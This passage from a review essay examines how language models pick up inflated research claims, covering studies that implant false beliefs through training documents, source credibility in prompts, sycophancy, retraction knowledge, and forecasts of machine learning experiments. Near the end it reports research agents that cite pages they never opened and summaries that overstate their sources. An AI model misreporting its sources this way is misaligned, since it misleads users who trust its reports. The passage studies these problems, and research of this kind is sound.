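Slocum and colleagues found that the more probability a model assigned to a false claim before training, the more firmly it tended to believe the claim afterward. Overclaimed results are closer to plausible claims than to outlandish ones. It's easy to believe that a new optimizer is somewhat faster than an old one, because some are. Extra reasoning might not undo such a belief. When the researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model more time to scrutinise the claims, its answers barely changed, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

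A single overclaimed paper, however, supplies far less text than these experiments used. Models usually came to believe a claim after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Few methods have that much written about them, although a popular one might, once blog posts, tutorials and the related-work sections of other papers have repeated its headline number. The threshold also comes from concentrated training on a finished model, so it can't be applied directly to pretraining, where the same documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well as using 40,000 different ones.

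### Consistent errors and scattered ones

The effect of repetition doesn't show whether models tend to favour the truth when true and false claims are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

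Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one can overstate a model's preference for truth. Suppose an error can take ten forms, and a model copies the frequencies in its training data, giving 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any particular wrong answer, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov avoided this problem by comparing the probability of the correct answer with the total probability of all the wrong answers his error generator could have produced. A model that only copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure.

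By this measure, the correct answer scored 59.0% against random errors in the largest of the main models, which had 86 million parameters. The simpler comparison with a single wrong answer would have given 77.6%. Against the single false rule, the correct answer scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long, so the model showed no preference for it. The contrast was similar in models of up to 3 billion parameters, where the correct answer scored 54–57% against random errors and about 50% against a false rule.

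When errors were consistent, the model favoured whichever rule was more common in the training data. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, the model favoured the false solution in 90% of comparisons. This is the expected result for a model with no preference for truth.

A misprinted accuracy figure resembles a random error, because another paper is unlikely to contain the same misprint. An untuned baseline is more like a false rule, since it makes every new optimizer look better than it is. Krestnikov's results suggest that training might partly filter out the misprints but leave the effect of bad baselines in place. This is an analogy, though, and his models were small. Real papers also contain context that his maths problems lacked. In one further test, the correct answer also beat a single consistent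 rule, with 55.6%, so a consistent error doesn't always win. Krestnikov couldn't explain this result.

### Why the experiments appear to disagree

Sources mattered to Krasheninnikov's and Li's models but hardly at all to Slocum's. The experiments differ in two ways that could account for this:

| Experiment | Did the training documents conflict? | What could have taught the model to trust a source? | Effect of the source |
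|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Yes, in the first stage | Answers that matched one tag and contradicted the other | Small but clear |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, with equal numbers on each side | Earlier pretraining, or extra biographies that took sides | Modest, and larger with one-sided support |
| Slocum and colleagues | No, apart from unrelated web pages | Earlier pretraining only | None found for names and institutions |

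A slight preference for one source can determine which of two equally common claims the model gives. But when 40,000 documents all agree, belief may already be so strong that a better source can't add much. Also, the made-up tags helped the model predict, within the experiment, whether a claim agreed with other text. A famous university's name may never have done that for claims about cakes, so training may not have taught the model to give the name any weight.

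All four experiments fit the interpretation that training gives a claim influence to the extent that learning it helps the model predict other text. Repetition is the most obvious case, because a model that has learned a claim will better predict the next repetition. Agreement makes a claim useful for prediction indirectly, and a source's name does so only where the name has carried information about what other documents contain. This interpretation is untested, because nobody has varied repetition, agreement and source reliability together in one pretraining run.

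If this account is right, a model's chance of moving from 0.9 towards 0.4 depends on how much text reflects how a method actually performs. AdamW and Muon appear in many independent comparisons that a model can learn from. For a method that only its inventors have tested, the model has one optimistic paper and perhaps some summaries of it. The training experiments contain no real research results, so finding out whether models do better on independently tested methods requires measuring their forecasts.

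### Sources named in a prompt

Researchers can also put conflicting claims into a prompt and see which one a model follows. This takes much less compute than training, and in prompts the source of a claim does affect models' answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, company or event. They first recorded each model's answer when the tables had no sources, then credited the tables to different kinds of source and measured how the probabilities of the answers changed.

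The models generally followed government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. But repetition could reverse these preferences. When a social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's conflicting table once, all the models shifted towards the social media version, by an average of about 30 percentage points.

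That repetition added no evidence, because the same user was the source both times. When two different users each had their own copy of the table, the average shift was 34 points, only slightly more. When both users' names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of independent sources. Telling them to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. A model given five web pages that repeat one paper's two-point gain could make the same mistake.

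Schuster and colleagues had models choose immediately, without reasoning, and most of those models are now old. Newer models also respond to a source's stated reliability. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed the claim more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

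Shapira and colleagues argue that much of what is called sycophancy happens because the model gives an unsupported claim too much weight when it updates its beliefs, rather than because it is trying to please the user. Their evidence is that models followed a user's false belief about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would.

A sceptical model can be harder to mislead but also harder to correct. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A model like Opus 5 might resist an inflated abstract in its prompt but also dismiss the re-evaluation that refutes it.

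Preferences like these don't establish what a model will learn in training. A prompt shows the model both claims and their sources together, and usually asks it to choose. In training, the model processes one document at a time, with no question to answer, and a document that contradicts the first may come a month later or never. In the disclaimer experiment, models that recognised a false document when they read it in a prompt still learned its claim in training.

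Models also treat facts given in the prompt differently from facts learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model. On simple questions, the model presented them as its own knowledge only 9% of the time. When it went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. They then trained the model to absorb whatever fact appeared in a special part of the prompt, which raised the rate to 86% for facts it hadn't trained on. But it still defended those facts less firmly when challenged than a model that had learned the same kind of fact from documents.

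When a model takes a claim from a source in the prompt, the user can often see that and check it. The model is more likely to state a claim it learned in training as fact, without citing a source.

### Whether models learn corrections

Retractions are a direct way to test whether models learn corrections, because the original paper and its retraction are both public and the right answer is known. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave the models each article's title and abstract, without web access, and asked whether it had been retracted.

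| Model | Retracted articles it recognised | Retracted articles it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

The models had learned something about which articles were retracted, because all three recognised the same 14, when fewer than one would be expected if their answers were unrelated. Given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 unretracted articles, they falsely claimed a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 usable answers. But they missed so many retractions that their discrimination was just 0.56 to 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

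Even that result may overstate the models' ability to recognize retracted articles. The retracted articles were famous, while the others were ordinary articles from eight journals, so a model could do this well partly by associating certain well-known papers with controversy. A fairer test would compare the retracted articles with famous, disputed papers that have not been retracted. The models' explanations for real retractions were also often wrong, even when detailed.

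A different question might have elicited more knowledge of retractions. The models' answers often included the explanation that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that the answers were based on whether the prompt contained a notice, not on information from training. Thelwall acknowledges that other prompts or models could give different results. His experiment doesn't show whether a model never learned about a retraction or learned about it without connecting it to the abstract.

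Thelwall also asked the models whether the articles in the eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 reported errors in at least 97% of each journal's articles, and no model reported them in fewer than 58% of any journal's articles. When Thelwall checked 30 of the articles himself, he found only two plausible cases, both too complex to be sure about. The models reported errors in most articles but had predicted almost no retractions when he asked about those, so their answers seem to depend more on the question than on the paper.

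A famous retraction should be one of the easier corrections for a model to learn, because the journal issues a notice that names the paper, and news sites and blogs repeat it. But if a fair test shrinks an optimizer's claimed twofold speedup to 10%, the correction may be a single row in a table in another paper, while the original abstract stays online unchanged.

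## How well models predict which methods work

A model that never learned of a correction to a paper might still doubt the paper's original claim if the rest of its training taught it how such experiments tend to turn out. Researchers can test this by asking a model to predict an experiment's result and then running the experiment. A new result is better for checking the prediction than a published one, which may be inflated.

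### Forecasts of 288 small experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The tasks included flagging toxic comments, identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. Each task began with a working solution that would have placed near the middle of the public leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed and implemented four changes to that solution, then two further changes to each of the four results. That made 12 ideas per model on each task, or 288 in total.

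Half of the ideas came from prompts for changes that would improve the score. The other half came from prompts for changes that would make the score worse but that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. This gave a fairly even mix of gains and losses.

Five models then predicted the score after each change. Each model received the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact edit to the code. Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the outcomes on that task (σ) to pool results measured in dollars with those measured in percentages. They dropped 19 ideas because of failed runs or unusable predictions, which left 269.

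Their main measure was R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with another set accounts for. It is 0 when there is no such relationship and 1 when all the points lie on a line. The last column estimates how much of the best idea's gain someone would get by running only the model's favourite, assuming that predictions and outcomes follow bell curves:

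| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so someone who always answered "worse" would have been right at most 57% of the time. All five models did better than that, and better still on changes larger than a quarter of σ. The direction of smaller changes may depend on chance, since Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once.

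Accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Some of that variation is probably noise, because each task had at most 36 ideas.

One of the most accurate predictions was about a change that probably relied on data leakage. In a task about which requests for free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column for the giver's username, if known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and the actual gain was 2.75σ. A known giver more or less implies that somebody gave a pizza, so the column would be useless for a new request that nobody has answered yet. In a task about dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger and expected this to make the results worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a loss, of 1.29σ, but the change produced a gain of 1.00σ.

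The models showed no sign of favouring their own ideas. A model's prediction for its own idea was only 0.01σ higher than other models' predictions for the same idea, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ. Results also depended little on which model wrote the code. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of σ of each other for 58 of them. More reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models, raising R² for Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49, but had no clear effect on the other two.

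### Whether the models underestimate effects

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much ideas change the score. They regressed each model's predictions on the actual changes, and every slope was below 1. For Opus 5.5 the slope was 0.61, so an actual change of 2σ went with a predicted change of about 1.2σ. If this conclusion were right, it would be evidence against the worry that training on overclaimed papers makes models overestimate how much ideas help.

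A slope below 1 doesn't show that a forecaster underestimates large changes, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also get one. Suppose every outcome is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The forecaster can foresee the first part, but the second is luck, so she always predicts the first part alone. When she predicts +1, the outcome is either 2 or 0, which matches her prediction on average. The largest outcomes are the ones where luck helped. Whenever the outcome is 2, she had predicted only 1, so anyone who starts from the outcomes will think she underestimates large changes by half.

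In this example, the slope of predictions on outcomes and R² are both 0.5. They are always equal for a calibrated forecaster. The slope of predictions on outcomes is their covariance divided by the variance of the outcomes, and the slope of outcomes on predictions is the same covariance divided by the variance of the predictions. The product of these slopes is R². Calibration means that the second slope is 1, so the first equals R².

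If Opus 5.5 were calibrated, its slope would therefore be 0.49. The actual slope of 0.61 is higher, which means that its predictions are somewhat too large. Dividing R² by the reported slope gives the slope in the other direction, which shows by how much. The values in the last column are not from Bansal and colleagues but a new calculation from their rounded figures:

| Model | Reported slope (predictions on outcomes) | Slope if calibrated (equal to R²) | Calculated slope (outcomes on predictions) |
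|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

When Opus 5.5 predicts that one idea will beat another by 1σ, the real difference averages about 0.8σ. For Kimi K3, it is closer to 0.6σ. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the Opus 5.5 figure, which is a little too low because ideas that build on each other aren't independent. Random variation between training runs would lower both R² and the reported slope, but it wouldn't bias the calculated slope.

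The models exaggerated losses as well as gains, which is different from expecting methods to work. All the fitted lines pass close to zero, so the models predicted roughly no change on average for ideas that made no difference. This is mild evidence against general optimism. However, the prompt included a warning that changes sometimes make the score worse and an instruction to predict honestly, "negative outcomes included", which an engineer asking about a new optimizer is unlikely to add.

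### What the Kaggle tasks leave out

The ideas in this experiment were familiar, such as averaging two models' predictions or adding a taxi's distance from the airport as an input. People have tried these techniques on thousands of datasets and written about the results. They have also discussed these particular competitions in public, so the models' training data may have included similar solutions. No prompt contained a published claim. The results therefore show that the best models have decent practical judgment about standard techniques, but not whether a model would discount the abstract about the imaginary optimizer, which only its inventors have tested.

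*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes closer to those that machine learning papers propose. It collects 2,653 experiments in nine settings, mostly training small language models, which took more than 171,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The changes ranged from learning-rate schedules to new architectures and optimizers. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each change would improve on a fixed starting recipe. The paper scores these predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the changes matches the real one and 0 when the two are unrelated.

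Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five of the settings without seeing any earlier results, and 0.77 when it could read the results of other changes in the same setting. Part of that improvement must come from details of the setting that no paper could have supplied, so results from different settings are a fairer test of what the literature had failed to teach it. In five settings where researchers pretrained a language model, 244 results from the other four raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. Opus 5 had presumably read many papers on pretraining, but it still learned something from these results that applied to a different setting.

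Extra reasoning improved predictions much less than earlier measurements did. In one setting, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding earlier results at low effort increased it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues also tested 13 models in this setting, and the weakest model with earlier results beat the strongest model without them. The literature may not have covered many of the changes, so these results don't show that it misled the models.

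One case suggests that a model can do better than repeat a method's reputation. The Nanochat recipe already uses the Muon optimizer, and one proposed change was a variant of Muon. A simple statistical method, which averages the results of the most similar past changes, predicted that the variant would improve the error measure by 0.018, because such changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant made the error worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035, without seeing any past results. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how often a model gets such cases right.

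The evidence on newly published ideas is older and less encouraging. Wen, Si and colleagues found in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) that models without special training did no better than chance at picking which of two ideas from a conference paper had scored higher. They took the right answers from the papers' own tables, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what authors report.

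### Which hypotheses models propose

The ideas a model proposes can also reveal what it expects. Bao and colleagues found a low rate of null hypotheses, but they counted only those that actually predicted no effect, for example that bilingualism makes no difference to a mental skill once family income is taken into account. They excluded routine "no difference" hypotheses stated only as the formal opposite of the favoured one. Each model proposed as many hypotheses as the original authors had, and a set counted if it included at least one null.

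Nearly all of the 26 models proposed a null for fewer than 0.4% of papers, compared with 0.8% for the human authors. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. Giving the models a paper's full introduction made no systematic difference. The gap also appeared with journal articles from 2026, which the models can't have seen in training. Humans proposed nulls in about 1.0% of those, and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

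*Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that publication bias now affects AI research tools directly because it is part of their training data. The paper does not measure this effect, and the survey results have at least three other possible explanations. The prompt asked for "publishable" hypotheses, so a model with information about how rarely journals accept null results might omit them even where it predicts no effect. The authors also had preliminary results and years of experience that the models were not given.

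Post-training is the third possibility, and the evidence for it is stronger than the overall finding of no consistent difference suggests. Bao and colleagues compared three small models before and after post-training. Afterward, Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer nulls and Ministral-3B 91% fewer, while OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. In two of the three models, then, most of the nulls disappeared during post-training, when the model was no longer learning mainly from papers. Three models are too few to settle whether post-training is the cause, but these results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to the literature.

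The rate at which a model proposes null hypotheses is a poor guide to which effects it predicts are real. Scientists might still predict no effect in only 0.8% of papers even if 60% of the effects they propose did not exist. Matching the human rate exactly would not make a model better at predicting which effects are real.

### Models as judges of ideas

The other half of the survey tested judgment. Bao and colleagues invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate hypotheses that models had written about puzzles from the scientists' own papers, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 sets of ratings. They rated the hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue the idea.

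Three models rated the same hypotheses as the scientists, and their scores correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any quality. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores widened the spread by only 0.33 points. The models also overrated the novelty of machine-written ideas relative to the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine-written ideas 7.3 and the authors' ideas 6.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.7 and 4.4.

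A model that approves of nearly every idea is like the forecaster who answers 0.9 for every optimizer. But the models' ratings were closest to the scientists' on probability, the quality that matters most for choosing a method, and the models did not rate machine-written ideas as significantly more probable than human ones. The scientists' ratings are also opinions, and nobody tested the hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether the lenient models or the harsh scientists were more accurate.

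Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's preferences, on pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist. The biology version picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated more probable 67% of the time and the more novel one 69% of the time. Three leading existing reward models scored between 47% and 55%. Independent reviewers of conference papers agree 61% of the time on which of two papers is better, although that is a different task.

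A model can learn expert taste from a modest amount of data, but it also learns the experts' errors. Scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were likely to be true, and they judged this partly from the same literature the models were trained on. A reward model trained on their opinions of optimizers could learn to prefer widely praised ones.

### Null statements in recent papers

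Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of AI's influence in published research. They searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 for statements that something had no effect or made no difference. On average over the period, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science had no such statement. That share was falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose in both fields. The rise was sharper in medicine, where more of the research involves AI.

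The timing is consistent with language models affecting which questions scientists ask, but other things also changed after 2022. Bao and colleagues suggest that research may have shifted towards topics with a lot of data, where large samples make non-significant findings rarer. They also tested a simpler explanation, that language models remove null statements when they polish text. They had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements didn't change. Polishing alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though authors in 2023 were using much weaker models, which might have edited less carefully.

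The paper also includes a simulation in which suppressed null results inflate estimates of small effects. Its settings are illustrative, so it shows only what could happen. If the trend is real and continues, future training corpora will contain proportionally fewer statements that something doesn't work. The analysis didn't cover machine learning papers, so whether they show the same trend is unknown.

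### Forecasts in other sciences

The clearest reports that models overestimate effect sizes come from social science. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate American participants in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, but they were systematically too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes similar results from Cui and colleagues, whose simulated participants also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

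Publication bias could cause this, since a model that has read mostly about positive results might exaggerate those effects when it simulates people. The simulation method could also cause it, because real people are distracted, stubborn and different from each other, while a model playing a thousand of them may respond to the same message far more uniformly.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast effects directly instead of through simulation. She gave them the plans that economists had registered before running their trials and compared the forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. On the 862 questions with results published after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended, the model's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always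 forecasting no effect.

The forecasts were also close to calibrated. The fitted lines for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra had slopes of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.86. Vivalt presents the lines as evidence of calibration, so they probably show how actual effects rise with predicted ones. If so, the models exaggerate differences between effects by about 10–15%, less than the best model did on the Kaggle tasks. If the lines instead show how predicted effects rise with actual ones, the exaggeration could be greater, for the same reason that undermined Bansal and colleagues' conclusion. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75–83% of the time. Only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, was clearly overconfident, with ranges that contained the result 65% of the time.

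Economics has publication bias too, so these results are evidence that a biased literature doesn't automatically produce badly inflated forecasts. They come from newer models than GPT-4 and from trials with unusually detailed plans, which Vivalt notes may be the easiest to forecast. Registration also gives researchers less room to choose which results to report. Machine learning papers have no such rule, so researchers can try forty settings and report only one.

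### Methods whose gains disappeared

The most informative experiment for machine learning would ask models about named methods that looked good when their inventors published them but did worse in a fair test. No such study appears to have been published. The closest is a plan in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) to give models the starting information for 200–500 completed clinical trials and ask how likely each was to succeed. The paper predicts that the models will overestimate the chances of the trials that failed.

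That comparison has the same flaw as the slope in the Kaggle study, because it starts from the outcomes. A calibrated forecaster who gives every trial a 40% chance will look too optimistic about the failures and too pessimistic about the successes. A fair test would compare the average probability the model gives to all the trials with the share that succeeded. Trials that have already finished pose another problem, because the model may have read the results.

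A test on machine learning methods would have plenty of material. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that claimed to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning. The gains vanished because the papers had reported much too low scores for the original models. It would be better to test models on every method that one team set out to re-test, whatever the result, such as the eleven optimizers that Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned on comparable budgets. A list of only famous disappointments would make any model appear to overestimate how often methods work.

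If the re-test came out after a model's training data ended, the model has to judge the original claim on its merits. With a re-test published well before then, the test is whether the model learned the correction. The wording of the questions also needs to vary, because the models in Thelwall's study reported errors in most articles when he asked about errors. A model might give a very different opinion of a method when an engineer asks which optimizer to use than when asked whether a paper is overclaimed.

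Eleven optimizers are too few to measure discrimination. With forty methods, half of which held up, a model that guessed at random would score between 0.32 and 0.68 about 95% of the time, so only a very good model could be distinguished from one that was guessing. With 400 methods, the range would narrow to between 0.44 and 0.56. Gross overconfidence would be easier to detect, because even with forty methods, an average prediction of 90% would be far from the 50% that held up. The ICML reproduction challenge could supply hundreds of claims, but someone would first have to resolve the many that are marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another.

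## What research agents do with an inflated literature

A model that overestimates published methods does harm only when the error changes a decision. A research agent mostly decides which methods to test and whether to test a method before relying on it.

### When an overestimate changes the decision

Suppose an agent can choose from four methods and can afford to test two. The table gives each method's true chance of working and the agent's estimates after it has read one of two imaginary literatures. Both literatures inflate the chances by 45 percentage points on average:

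| Method | True chance | Estimate under equal inflation | Estimate when fashionable methods get more inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 65% |
| B | 40% | 85% | 55% |
| C (fashionable) | 20% | 65% | 95% |
| D (fashionable) | 10% | 55% | 85% |

Under equal inflation, the agent tests A and B, the same methods it would choose if it knew the true chances. If the methods succeed or fail independently, it has a 70% chance of finding at least one that works. Under uneven inflation, it tests C and D, and the chance falls to 28%. An agent with money for four tests would eventually test A and B too, so it would waste time and computing power but still find any method that works.

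Equal inflation becomes harmful once the agent can skip the test. Suppose that adopting a method gains $100,000 if it works and loses $100,000 if it doesn't, and that a conclusive test costs $10,000. The test is worth its price when the method's chance of working is between 10% and 90%. Below 10%, the agent should reject the method without testing it, and above 90%, it should adopt the method untested. The agent puts method A's chance at 95%, so it adopts A untested and expects to gain $90,000. Since A's true chance is 50%, the average gain is zero. Testing first would have gained $40,000 on average.

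Some machine learning results are more inflated than others, at least among those that researchers have re-tested. An agent that tried optimizers in order of claimed speedup would try Soap after Muon, MARS, Cautious AdamW and Sophia, although Wen, Hall and colleagues found Soap about as fast as Muon and faster than the others. It is unclear whether agents choose this way, and no study appears to have measured whether they favour fashionable methods. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at autonomous machine learning research, lists bias towards training data first among six recurring failures. But people selected the ideas for the paper that the project submitted to a conference, so that paper is weak evidence of what the agents would have picked.

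### The null result gap

*Dead Science Walking* proposes measuring inflation by the *null result gap*, the reported success rate minus the survival rate. For psychology, it subtracts the replication rate from one project, about 36% of 100 studies, from a reported success rate of about 92%, which gives a gap of 0.56. Its estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. The paper describes all three as rough orders of magnitude.

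A different comparison gives the psychology figure some support. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a study of registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Of 152 standard psychology papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. The 52-point difference is close to the estimated gap, but researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

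A replication rate also differs from a survival rate because replications can fail even when the finding is true, which is also why a coding agent's failed reproduction proves little. If replications succeed on 60% of true findings and 5% of false ones, a 36% success rate implies a survival rate of 56%. The gap would then be 0.36.

None of the estimates comes from machine learning. The nearest figures are for neural networks that solve fluid equations, where 93% of papers claimed to beat conventional solvers and only three of the ten re-tested claims held up. Taken at face value, the gap between the share of papers claiming success and the share of claims that held up is 0.63. But McGreivy and Hakim re-tested papers whose baselines they could improve on, so their sample probably overstates the failure rate. If 30% of the weak or doubtful comparisons held up along with all 14 of the fair ones,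 43% of claims would hold up and the gap would be 0.50. This adjusted figure still relies on ten papers in one specialty.

### The amplification index

*Dead Science Walking* argues that automated research widens the gap in three stages. Searches find positive papers more easily than null results, models turn mixed evidence into a confident story, and automated judges reward confident claims. The paper assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and their product is an *amplification index* of about 2.18.

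These multipliers are assumptions, loosely based on studies of related problems. The 1.4 for searching, for example, draws on a finding that researchers were 40 percentage points more likely to publish strong results than null ones. That finding concerns what researchers publish, not what a search engine retrieves. The paper also reports index values of 1.52 and 1.33 for smaller multipliers. The index can't fall below 1 because its definition doesn't allow a multiplier below 1, so it can't represent a stage that corrects errors, such as running an experiment.

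The paper also defines the index in two ways. Its formula gives 2.18, but a worked example multiplies that by psychology's gap of 0.56 and gets 1.22. The paper says neither number is a probability, and it is hard to see what either one measures. Neither can be the factor by which the gap grows. With a survival rate of 36%, the gap can't exceed 0.64, or 1.14 times its original size, because no literature can report success more than 100% of the time. If the multipliers applied to the odds of a positive report instead, the reported success rate would rise from 92% to 96% and the gap from 0.56 to 0.60. Biases at several stages could well add up, but 2.18 is not an estimate of how much.

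The paper's four failure modes don't depend on the index:

- **Confident rediscovery:** an agent proposes an idea that experiments have already refuted. The paper's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. Many early papers supported it, but a large replication did not.
- **Ghost evidence accumulation:** several agents read the same biased papers and reach the same false conclusion, and later agents count them as independent sources.
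- **Replication laundering:** one agent cites another's claim, and the claim then reappears as a confirmation although nobody repeated the experiment.
- **Confidence miscalibration:** an agent is highly confident in a hypothesis that has little or no replication behind it.

The evidence for problems such as confident rediscovery and replication laundering is mostly indirect. In one study the paper cites, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. This behavior is close to confident rediscovery. By its own account, the paper has no direct evidence of replication laundering.

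### Summaries that go beyond their sources

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied the middle stage, where a model summarises papers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, they compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which came from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

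Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When models were asked only to summarise the abstracts, generalised conclusions appeared in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, 46 of DeepSeek's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Claude models did not generalise significantly more than the abstracts did. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. In summaries of full medical articles, the models' odds of generalising were nearly five times those of experts who had summarised the same articles for a medical publication.

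This measure is strict, because changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a generalisation even if the claim is true. It would also register fewer generalisations in machine learning, where authors already write in the present tense that their optimizer "outperforms" others. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems that search the web and write long reports. For each conclusion in a report, one agent gathered supporting passages from the cited documents and another gathered passages that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. On one benchmark, 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, a level the researchers consider materially misleading. The share was just over half for Claude Opus 5.5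 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Of the scores of 3 or more that a human rater checked, the rater agreed with only 62%, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The systems often cited pages they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both relied on search snippets for the rest. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the systems the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less. A faithful summary of an inflated paper would still get a perfect score, so more careful reading reduces the inflation that systems add but doesn't remove inflation already in the paper.

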